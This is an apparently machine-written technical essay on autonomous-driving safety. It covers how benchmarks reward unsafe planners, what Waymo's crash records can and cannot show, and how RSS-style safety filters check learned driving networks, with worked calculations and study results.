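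Bench2Drive runs in CARLA, a simulator with artificial graphics, and sends the planner new sensor data after every step. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. Guan and colleagues point out that researchers who use CARLA often train their networks on drives by a rule-based expert or one trained by reinforcement learning. A network that scores well there may therefore have learned by copying a hand-written driver.

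Hand-written refinement can also raise a learned planner's score. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a layer that adjusts the planner's trajectories, using a term for progress and a geometric feasibility test. Over 220 routes, the layer raised the driving score of the learned planner VAD by 13.6 points and reduced its collisions from 117 to 97.

### Why a competitive planner need not be safe

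These results show that hand-written planners can still compete with some learned planners on some tests, but not that the competitive ones are safe. The best one in Look's study hit a car in at least 131 of 436 runs. It avoids the predicted positions of other cars, whereas RSS leaves enough room for the worst behaviour it assumes of them. PDM-Closed's collision check has the same weakness. At 30 m/s, it would accept a 20-metre gap behind a car travelling at the same speed, because it assumes that the car in front won't brake. RSS would require 116 metres with the default values.

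Benchmarks can also reward less safe driving. In tests of the refinement layer on 36 routes, removing the progress term cut collisions from ten to two but also lowered the driving score from 63.6 to 53.1. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested driving agents in CARLA on a corridor that two parked cars had made too narrow to pass. An agent that pushed through, touching the cars, averaged 52.2, while those that stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that Bench2Drive also uses CARLA's official driving score. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that, across eight models, Bench2Drive's separate comfort score mostly measured how long the car stood still.

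A planner trained to raise a score may get worse at whatever the score leaves out. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared 42 pairs of trajectories on NAVSIM. One trajectory in each pair drove on the wrong side of the road, for an average of 8.8 metres. NAVSIM's first version scored both trajectories in a pair nearly the same because it gives driving direction no weight. Reinforcement learning raised one model's score from 86.3 to 90.5 but also made it drive against traffic more often. However, another model improved on both measures, and NAVSIM's second version penalises wrong-way driving.

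A planner with a high average score can also fail seriously in some cases. DiffusionDrive, a learned planner, averaged 88.1 on NAVSIM's first version, but Sural and Rajkumar found that it scored zero in 653 of 12,146 cases, or about one in nineteen, including cases where it collided or drove off the road. They reduced the number of zero scores to 340 by adding safety penalties in training and choosing among alternative trajectories.

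Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about rare crashes. Val14 has 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each, or about 4.7 hours of driving. Completing them all without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that a planner fails less than about once every hour and a half of similar driving. Mobileye's target is ten million hours.

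## What crash records can show without a proof

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, or about nine million hours at 30 mph, while a benchmark such as nuPlan covers only a few hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that no practical amount of driving could show that a car was safe enough.

### The argument from rare events

Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each hour of driving, and it drives for 1/p hours, long enough to expect one such crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the probability of no fatal crash is still at least e⁻², or about 14%. If the hours are independent, the exact probability is (1 − p)^(1/p), which is close to e⁻¹, or 37%, for small p. So more than a third of the time, the car would have the same record as a car that never crashes.

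"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" estimates that it would take 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car is a thousand times safer than people. Showing that it matches human drivers would take 30 million miles, the paper's estimate of how far people drive per fatal crash.

Both figures are too low. To be 95% confident that the hourly risk of a fatal crash is no higher than p, a company needs about 3/p hours without one, because the chance of going that long without a fatal crash at risk p is e⁻³, or about 5%. Human drivers also do better than the 2017 paper assumed. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2024, or one per 83 million, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. With both corrections, a company would need 250 million miles without a death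 to show that it matches human drivers and 250 billion to show a thousandfold improvement. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so 250 billion miles would take it about 1,200 years.

The thousandfold target is only a guess about what the public will accept, and waiting to meet it can do harm. Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Releasing cars sooner still requires evidence that they are safer than people, but that evidence is much easier to get. The 2017 proof is about distinguishing an imperfect car from a perfect one. Comparing a car with human drivers takes far fewer miles if the crashes being counted are common and the difference is large.

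### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo's data on its own crashes come from the reports that companies must file with the US road safety agency, NHTSA. Its human benchmarks come from *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo employees. The benchmarks are the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes divided by the miles people drove in the same areas, excluding freeways.

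The comparison needs several corrections. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, the early test areas had fewer crashes than the county average, but after the commercial launch the cars moved into areas where the human crash rate was over 30% above the average.

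Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Robotaxis usually crash with cars from outside their fleet, so comparing their rate with human drivers' crashes per mile would make them look up to twice as dangerous as they are.

The table gives the results through June 2026. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences. The 95% intervals treat the human rates as exact, which has little effect on the intervals because people drive billions of miles in these cities.

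| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

These intervals account only for chance, but the injury result doesn't depend heavily on the correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%.

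An outside study of crashes from 2021 to 2024 found broadly similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, describes the study in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers first judged which of the companies' reported crashes a person would have reported to the police, and only 22% qualified. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

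The two analyses differ more on individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of only 35%, while Waymo found a 90% reduction in injury crashes, its largest in any city. The analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but a single headline percentage hides a lot of variation. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

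Waymo's advantage also varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes, which the RSS safe distance addresses most directly, make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

These totals count crashes regardless of fault, and some crashes are hard to blame on anyone. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a teenager who got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona. The car braked hard but ran over the teenager's foot.

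Insurance claims come closer to answering the RSS question of who caused a crash, because they depend on liability. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

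### What the miles show about deaths

At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 3.3 deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, and its cars were in three, so between zero and three were fatal. If none were, that would be fairly good evidence of an improvement, since cars as dangerous as human drivers would have no fatal crashes over that distance only about 4% of the time. If all three were, Waymo's record would be about the same as the human one. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

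That could change soon if the improvement is large. If Waymo's cars cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, matching their reduction in injuries, the difference would typically become clear after about 500 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have had six deaths and Waymo about one. At the present pace, Waymo would reach that total in the second half of 2027. If its cars only halve the death rate, it would need about 1.3 billion miles and another five years.

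The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo's streets. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that the fatal crash rate was 7.5 times higher in Memphis than in Boston (*High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*). Most large cities had rates below the national average, but surface streets averaged 2.3 times the freeway rate. Until Waymo uses local rates for deaths, the expected number of deaths is uncertain.

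Deaths may not fall as much as injuries have. According to *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, fatal crashes include a larger share of single-vehicle crashes, head-on crashes and crashes with pedestrians or cyclists than injury crashes do. Waymo has 97% fewer single-vehicle injury crashes than human drivers and 93% fewer with pedestrians. Its record on head-on crashes is less clear. It had nine in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

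Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object, with good reason, to relying on such tests for new software. A simulator that accurately predicts one planner's crash rate may still be wrong about the next one's if the new planner occasionally makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses people, because the simulated drivers may not react as real ones would.

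### Starting again after every update

Under the 2017 argument, Waymo would have to restart its count of miles after every change to the planning software, because the change might introduce a new fault. Waymo instead combines the miles from all its software versions, on the grounds that dividing them would leave too few for each version.

How quickly crash records can show that an update made the cars less safe depends on how common the crash is. In a month, Waymo's cars drive about 17 million miles and have around 12 injury crashes, while human drivers would have 65 over the same distance. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, Waymo would know within a couple of weeks. But its cars have a serious crash only about once in 90 million miles, or every five months. If an update doubled that rate, Waymo would probably release several more versions before the crash records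 showed the problem.

Miles driven on earlier software versions are still some evidence of a new version's safety if most updates change little, but engineers need other evidence to show that they do. Waymo accepts this and uses a safety case to decide whether to release a new version, and later checks that decision against the crash record.

### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101. The DMV had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had taken corrective steps. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that another Waymo car had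 tried to pass a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the traffic behind them.

Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

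The DMV called the work-zone incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety", but they don't appear in Waymo's crash comparison. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune. Crash records don't include a dangerous drive through a work zone if the car happens to hit no one.

A safe-distance rule wouldn't have prevented these errors either, because a car can keep a safe distance from every vehicle and worker while driving down a closed lane. RSS would require it to brake for a parked lorry it detected there, but the proof applies only if the car has correctly identified which lanes it may use and who has right of way. RSS can also allow a car on a fast road to drive as if pedestrians will stay on the pavement, which would be dangerous in a work zone that the car hadn't recognised.

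In the police incident, the Waymo could also have obeyed all five RSS rules if it left enough room as it passed the patrol cars. Mobileye leaves this kind of problem to a vision-language model instead of RSS. Engineers could easily add a rule against entering closed lanes, but it is harder to make the car recognise from cones, signs and parked vehicles that a lane is closed.

The construction closure also shows a weakness in the 2017 calculation, which treats every hour of driving as independent. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, as three of them did here. A fleet can therefore drive millions of miles without a problem and then have several failures at one unusual site.

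### Tesla, Mobileye and the missing mileage

The federal crash reports don't include mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Without mileage, a crash count is hard to interpret. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, including any that happened under supervision. Ten crashes in five million miles would be a worse rate than Waymo's, but ten in 20 million would be a much better one.

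| Company | Published driverless miles | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million through June 2026 | Nobody at the wheel; remote staff can give the car information |
| Tesla | None | A driver supervises Full Self-Driving; some taxis have nobody at the wheel |
| Mobileye | None | A driver supervises SuperVision; Drive, the driverless system, was not in commercial use at the start of 2026 |

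*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports. This method can't show how often any of them crash, because a company that halved every type of crash would still have the same mix.

Tesla publishes figures for miles between collisions with Full Self-Driving, but these describe the software and an attentive driver together, so they can't be used for Tesla's driverless taxis. Crash rates also depend on where people use such software. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examined one manufacturer's claim that its more automated cars had a 43% lower crash rate than its less automated ones. After adjusting for the share of driving on freeways, it found a difference of 10%.

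As for Mobileye, no public crash record yet shows how a driverless car that follows RSS performs in commercial service.

### Why the records can't settle the dispute about design

Even if every company published its mileage, a comparison of crash rates wouldn't show which software design was safest. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras and a navigation map. If Tesla's taxis crashed more often, the cause could be the single network, the missing sensors or the streets they drive on. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's cars can also request help from remote staff in unusual situations, so the company's crash record partly reflects their work.

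Comparing Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers doesn't isolate the effect of its design either, because the human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at their phones. Any competent driving software would avoid those failings, whether engineers wrote its rules by hand or trained it end to end. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

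A fair test would run two designs in the same fleet, with the same sensors, streets and remote staff, and assign cars to them at random. If one design had Waymo's current rate of injury crashes and the other's rate was 20% lower, each would have to drive about 530 million miles for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo's whole fleet would need about five years to do that, and neither design could change during that time.

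## Formal rules as a check on a learned driver

Mobileye checks its learned planner's proposals against RSS before the car acts on them. Engineers call this kind of check a safety filter, and researchers are now testing similar filters on end-to-end networks.

### How a filter corrects a proposal

Suppose the cut-in has reached the point where the other driver clearly isn't going to stop drifting. Her car is 20 metres ahead at 25 m/s, and the self-driving car is travelling at 30 m/s. With the default RSS values, a filter would work as follows:

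1. It reads the network's proposal. The waypoints are half a second apart, and the spacing between them shrinks by half a metre each time, which amounts to braking at 2 m/s².
2. It calculates the safe distance from the sensing state. The result is 133 metres, so the 20-metre gap is dangerous.
3. It works out which accelerations RSS allows. For the one-second response time, the car may do anything except accelerate harder than 3.5 m/s². After that, it must brake at between 4 and 8 m/s².
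4. It compares the two. Braking at 2 m/s² is acceptable for the first second but not afterwards, so the filter then substitutes the nearest allowed value, 4 m/s².

If the other car holds its speed, the two speeds match when the gap is about 15 metres. The network would then stop braking, but RSS requires a gap of 89 metres at this speed, so the filter keeps the brakes on. It releases them about two seconds later, when the self-driving car has slowed to roughly 16 m/s (57 km/h) and a gap of 25 metres is enough.

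A filter can also replace the whole trajectory. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a verifier checks the planner's proposals, and a separate recovery policy takes over if none passes. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before the override. The safety layer sends the network the limits its proposal broke and requests a new proposal. If the new proposal passes, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car takes a simple safe action, such as stopping.

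### What the guarantee requires

Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, set out conditions under which a filter keeps a car safe with any driving network, however badly trained. Like the RSS proof, the argument is by induction. The car starts in a state from which a fallback manoeuvre would keep it safe. The filter allows an action only if the fallback would still work afterwards under every disturbance included in the filter's model, so the car always has at least one safe action at the next step.

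This argument fails if the filter has the wrong information. If the sensing state puts the merging car in the wrong lane, the filter may correctly apply the rule for an empty lane and let the network maintain the automated vehicle's speed.

The fallback must also be available. Under RSS, a car following another must be able to brake at 4 m/s², which ice may prevent. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) presents a filter that simulates several fallback manoeuvres in parallel and uses one that stays within the safety limits. In simulations that included changes in road friction, it failed less often than filters with a single fallback, but its safety result still assumes that engineers have certified the backup manoeuvres. Emergency braking doesn't automatically meet that condition. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which tests a filter on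 adaptive cruise control, cautions that an example of its emergency braking engaging doesn't show that the braking keeps the car safe.

Finally, the response time in the formula has to cover everything from sensing to braking. The calculation needn't take long. In the cruise-control tests, the controller and its filter took an average of two milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 6 centimetres. Generating a new trajectory with a large network could take much longer, and at that speed the car travels 3 metres every tenth of a second.

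The cut-in does not meet these conditions at the start, because the gap is far too short when the filter first has to act. If the merging car immediately braked at 8 m/s², the self-driving car would hit it despite the filter.

### Tests of RSS as a filter

The CARLA driving simulator has a built-in version of this design that uses Intel's open-source library. CARLA's *RSS Sensor* describes two parts. One finds dangerous situations and calculates the proper response, and the other changes the throttle, brake and steering commands to match. Intel's *FAQ* explains that the library has to run continuously and remember earlier steps. It needs that history because the proper response depends on which gap became unsafe last.

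The simulator supplies the true positions of other vehicles and the true state of the traffic lights, so CARLA's version tests the rules without perception errors. Its corrections are also crude. It stops a car from drifting sideways by steering the other way, which CARLA's code notes call "only a very rough solution". The brakes may not produce exactly the deceleration RSS requires, because the result depends on the car's weight and brake strength. CARLA's documentation suggests that a real car could instead adjust its planned trajectory and follow it using a control loop that runs more than a thousand times a second.

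*Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (Zhang, Kacem and colleagues) added an RSS-based checker to a driver trained by reinforcement learning. Others have built RSS into the planner itself. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) extended the rules for merging and used the safe distances to limit the shape of a hand-written planner's path. In a simulated merge, this planner needed 75 metres and 3.4 seconds, compared with 160 metres and 12.8 seconds for one without RSS.

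Those figures come from a version in which the merging car sends a radio message and the car on the main road slows to make room. Without that cooperation, the merge took 128 metres and 4.8 seconds. This was still better than the other planner's result, so RSS needn't make every merge slow. But the two planners differed in more than their use of RSS, and neither was a trained network, so the comparison doesn't show how well RSS corrects a learned driver's mistakes.

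### A guard on an end-to-end network

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested a safety filter on TransFuser v6, a leading end-to-end network that uses cameras, lidar and radar. "Neuro-symbolic" means combining a neural network with explicit rules. They left the network unchanged and put the filter between its output and the car's controls.

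The guard has five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance similar to the RSS one, but without the assumption that the car might accelerate during its response time. Most of the rules compare the car's speed with the highest speed from which it could still stop, which is √(2ad) for a braking rate a and a distance d to the hazard.

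Suppose a red light is 20 metres ahead and the guard assumes braking of 4 m/s². The highest safe speed is then 12.65 m/s, so a car travelling at 14 m/s is 1.35 m/s too fast. The guard divides the excess by a fixed comfort value, say 5 m/s, and requires at least 27% of full braking. If the network outputs 30% throttle and a slight turn, the guard replaces the throttle with 27% braking and leaves the steering alone. Engineers can trace each correction to the rule that caused it.

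Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guard in CARLA on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and layouts like those in training and the other uses unfamiliar ones. The table shows averages over three runs of each route.

| Measure | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, with guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, with guard |
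|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |

The paper's headline 15% improvement in success rate is relative. On unfamiliar routes, the guard raised the number of successful runs from 212 to 244 out of 300, a gain of 10.6 percentage points. A hand-written driver given the true positions of everything in the simulation succeeded in 95.3% of runs, so the guard closed less than half of the gap between the learned driver and the hand-written one.

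On the unfamiliar routes, runs with a pedestrian collision fell from 19 to 9, and runs where the car hit part of the road layout fell from 45 to 23. Runs with a vehicle collision fell only from 14 to 10, which could easily be chance, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of crash that RSS mainly addresses. The figures without the guard also come from the benchmark's public leaderboard rather than a new run by the same researchers, so small differences may reflect how each group ran the test.

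The guard made the car slower. The share of runs in which it drove too slowly rose from 72% to 92%, and the share that timed out rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The driving score hardly changed because it penalises delays as well as collisions. The researchers argue, reasonably, that a benchmark shouldn't treat a cautious stop and a crash as comparable failures.

In one successful example, the network mistook a painted wall across the road for open road, but the radar detected something solid and the guard braked. In a less successful one, the network planned a route into the oncoming lane. The guard could only stop the car, because it can block a dangerous plan but can't make a better one.

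Even with perfect perception, this guard would not give the full RSS guarantee, because it ignores obstacles outside a corridor around the network's planned path. If the network appears to be steering around an obstacle, the guard narrows the corridor to avoid blocking the manoeuvre. This avoids much needless braking for parked cars, but the check then depends partly on the plan it is checking.

### Varying the filter's caution

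A filter could be stricter only when the network is likely to make a mistake. Borquez and Fisac tested this idea in simulation with F1TENTH, a racing platform for small-scale cars. They trained a network to turn lidar scans into steering and speed commands on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners, then tested it on three tracks with sharper corners and right turns.

Their filter simulates three fallbacks, which are braking straight ahead, braking at full left lock and braking at full right lock. It measures h, the clearance from the edge of the track under the best of them. The network's action passes if

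h(next) − h(now) ≥ −γ h(now)

so the clearance may shrink by at most a fraction γ in each step. With a clearance of one metre, a cautious γ of 0.08 requires at least 92 centimetres at the next step, while a permissive γ of 0.55 requires only 45.

A second network, trained to reconstruct the lidar scans, supplies the confidence measure. It reconstructs familiar scans well and unfamiliar ones badly. The filter uses the permissive setting when the reconstruction is good and becomes more cautious as the reconstruction gets worse. The researchers ran 60 laps with each setting at the grip the filter assumed, and another 60 with much less grip but the same filter.

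| Filter | Crashes, expected grip | Lap time | Crashes, low grip | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Always cautious | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Varies with confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

When the grip matched the filter's assumption, even the permissive setting prevented every crash, as the theory predicts. With low grip, the guarantee no longer applied, but the variable filter still completed every lap and was half a second faster than the cautious one.

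The confidence measure can't detect low grip, however. It worked because the sharp corners, where low grip mattered most, were also unfamiliar to the network. On a familiar but icy road, the network's confidence could stay high, and the filter would then remain permissive. Sixty laps without a crash show, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate is below about 5% per lap. The filter also had to keep the car away only from fixed track edges, which is easier than allowing for other drivers.

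### Using the rules only in training

Engineers can also use safety rules to train the network without running those rules in the car. *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tian, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system called DRiF that is trained this way. Its rules come from an older model of driving risk, not from RSS, and they compare pairs of points on the road around the car. For example, a point that the car and another vehicle would occupy at the same time ranks as riskier than one where their paths cross at different times.

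The network learns to give the riskier point a higher score. If the scores are r₁ for the riskier point and r₂ for the safer one, the training penalty is

max(0, m − (r₁ − r₂))

where m is the required margin. With a margin of 1 and scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.4, so training pushes the scores further apart. This avoids having to decide exactly how risky each point is. When the researchers trained the network to match exact risk values instead, its success rate on Bench2Drive was 70.5%, compared with 75.9%.

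DRiF collided on 35 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes, compared with 50 for the strongest comparable network, and drove slightly faster. The guard, by contrast, reduced collisions but caused delay. DRiF's advantage appeared only when the networks received four camera frames at a time. With a single frame, DRiF collided on 56 routes and the comparable network on 45.

*SafeCast*, the forecasting system described earlier, uses RSS safe distances as inputs to a network that predicts where other vehicles will go. On the US motorway recordings, its typical error five seconds ahead was 2.89 metres, compared with 3.40 for the best earlier model. *SafeCast* calls its predictions "inherently safety-compliant", but the tests measured accuracy, not collisions. If the driver ahead is about to break the rules, the forecast should predict that rather than compliance.

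Neither system checks the final trajectory against a rule. Training reduces the average penalty over many examples, so a network may learn to keep away from merging cars in general and still drive into an unusual one. DRiF could mark that car's path as risky and still choose a trajectory through it, because its planner shares information with the risk map but isn't constrained by it.

Sural and Rajkumar's system, *DriveSafer*, also chooses between trajectories while the car is driving. It makes small changes to the network's top-ranked trajectory, adds the second- and third-ranked ones, and picks whichever scores as safest. Most of its improvement came from keeping the car on the road. The number of cases in which the car left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while the collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. This method doesn't guarantee safety either, because the safest available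 trajectory may still be dangerous.

### Shared perception errors

A filter on an end-to-end network often relies on the network's own perception. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard takes its object detections from the same calculation that produces the driving command. Waymo's learned checker also appears to use information from the model it checks.

As with Mobileye's two sensing systems, even a small share of errors common to the network and the filter can cause most of the overall failures. Suppose a network makes a dangerous proposal once in 1,000 hours, and the filter catches 99% of these proposals when its information is correct. If the information were always correct, one dangerous proposal would get through every 100,000 hours. If a fifth of the dangerous proposals result from perception errors that the filter shares, one gets through about every 4,800 hours.

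Bansal and colleagues address this with a separate obstacle detector that uses lidar and geometry instead of a trained network. Earlier work proved that the detector will find any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and its settings. If k were 0.01 and b were 30 centimetres, the detector would always find an obstacle 80 centimetres tall within 50 metres, but one 50 centimetres tall only within 20 metres. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² could then always stop in time for the taller obstacle at speeds up to about 88 km/h, and for the shorter one up to about 52 km/h.

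This is a much stronger answer than a second trained network, whose failures might not be independent of the first's. But the detector establishes only that something is there, and RSS requires much more information than that. Bansal and colleagues let their safety layer take lane positions from the trained network, and prove that this preserves the original guarantee under stated conditions on how faults spread between components. That guarantee covers missed obstacles, but not every mistake RSS is meant to prevent. Researchers also sometimes let the fallback use information that a real car wouldn't have. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), the fallback for a vision-language-action model reads other vehicles' true positions from the simulator.

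### Frequent overrides and reliance on the filter

Each unnecessary override brings back some of the delay that companies hoped to avoid by training a planner. On Bench2Drive, the guard lowered TransFuser v6's success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. Guan and colleagues warn that a strict filter can also leave the car stuck or make it brake abruptly, which increases the risk of a rear-end crash. They want researchers to report what triggers a filter, how often it intervenes and how it affects progress and comfort.

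Requesting a new trajectory from the network should make some full stops unnecessary, and varying the filter's caution saved about a second per lap in the racing tests. Engineers can also give the RSS results to the planner before it chooses a trajectory, which Intel suggests for learned planners too. In the cut-in, a planner that predicted that the filter would require a longer gap could begin slowing as soon as the other car started to drift, to avoid harder braking later. But none of these methods shortens the distance RSS requires, so a filter with the default values would still interrupt a network that had learned to follow as closely as people do.

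A network trained with a filter in place may also learn to rely on it. If the filter always brakes in time, training never includes the crash that the network's own proposal would have caused. *ShieldNN* (2020) reports an experiment in the CARLA simulator in which two agents learned to drive among obstacles, one with a filter and one without. The agent with the filter collected 28% more reward and had only three collisions in 60,000 episodes. The paper attributes those collisions to differences between the filter's model of the car and the simulator's. The agent with the filter also earned about as much reward as an agent trained on an empty road. The filter and network performed well together, but these results don't show how much of the obstacle avoidance the network had learned.

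Engineers can avoid this by adding the filter only after training, as Patiño Idarraga and colleagues did, or by penalising the network in training whenever the filter intervenes. With the first method, though, an override can put the car in a situation the network rarely saw in training, such as travelling at 57 km/h on a fast motorway after another car cuts in, and the network's next proposals may be worse.

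Engineers can come to rely on the filter too. Guan and colleagues point out that filters can hide a planner's weaknesses, because a low crash rate may reflect either good driving or constant correction. Engineers could tell which by testing the network in simulation with and without the filter. On the road, they could spot a problem from a rise in overrides after a software update, long before it showed up in crash records.

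## Does the turn to learned driving count against formal safety models?

A filter such as RSS can run alongside a trained network, but companies might still come to see it as one more hand-built part to remove. If they did, formal safety models in other open physical settings, such as homes and hospitals, could go the same way. The argument for expecting this runs as follows:

1. Learned components overtake hand-built ones as data and computing power grow.
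2. Formal safety models are hand-built.
3. Driving shows the overtaking under way in an open physical setting, even though mistakes there can kill people.
4. Engineers will therefore abandon formal models in other such settings too.

The argument starts from Sutton's bitter lesson, which others have applied to driving. The blogger krim wants engineers to "embrace general models that scale with compute and data", and criticises the roboticist Wolfram Burgard for relying on separate systems and explicit rules. Elluswamy's slides in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* list agreement with the bitter lesson among the advantages of end-to-end driving, but also list "interpretability and safety guarantees" as a main challenge. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, doubts more generally that explicit software "will outperform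 machine learning at the things machine learning is best at".

A safety rule can lose its value as driving software improves, even though the two don't compete. Suppose a filter enforcing the rule brakes needlessly once every 100 hours, and the driving network proposes something dangerous once every 1,000 hours. About one override in eleven then prevents something dangerous. If training makes dangerous proposals a thousand times rarer, only about one override in 10,000 does. If one needless stop in 10,000 also causes a rear-end crash, the filter causes about as many crashes as it could prevent, and a sensible company would remove or loosen it.

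This argument is stronger than the analogy with chess or Go because it doesn't require the network to do the filter's job. But it depends on the rate of needless braking, which engineers can reduce, and on knowing that the network has become that reliable.

### What adoption shows

No company sells a car with a proof that it will never crash. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) uses this as an argument against proposals to prove that AI systems are safe in the physical world. He calls self-driving cars "an excellent reference case" because they rely heavily on machine learning, lives depend on them, and companies have invested a lot in them. He argues that proofs of physical safety would be so valuable that examples would already exist if they were remotely practical.

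Dickson makes a similar point about the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the lander fail, but they had no proof that it would land. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect code would leave the other 80%.

Dickson's inference holds for unconditional guarantees, but RSS never offered those. Mobileye does supply carmakers with SuperVision, a driver-assistance system whose driving decisions RSS constrains, but the RSS proof covers those decisions only while its assumptions hold. Dickson's view allows for such conditional proofs, since he expects formal methods to make cars safer through onboard proofs about the cars' approximate models of the world.

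Sales are also a poor measure of rare failures. Someone who drives 300 hours a year for 50 years drives for 15,000 hours in total. If the car fails once in 100,000 hours, the driver has about a 14% chance of experiencing a failure. If it fails once in ten million hours, the chance is 0.15%. Most owners of either car would never see a failure, but they would soon notice if their car hesitated at every merge. Buyers will therefore tend to reward smooth driving more than a hundredfold improvement in safety.

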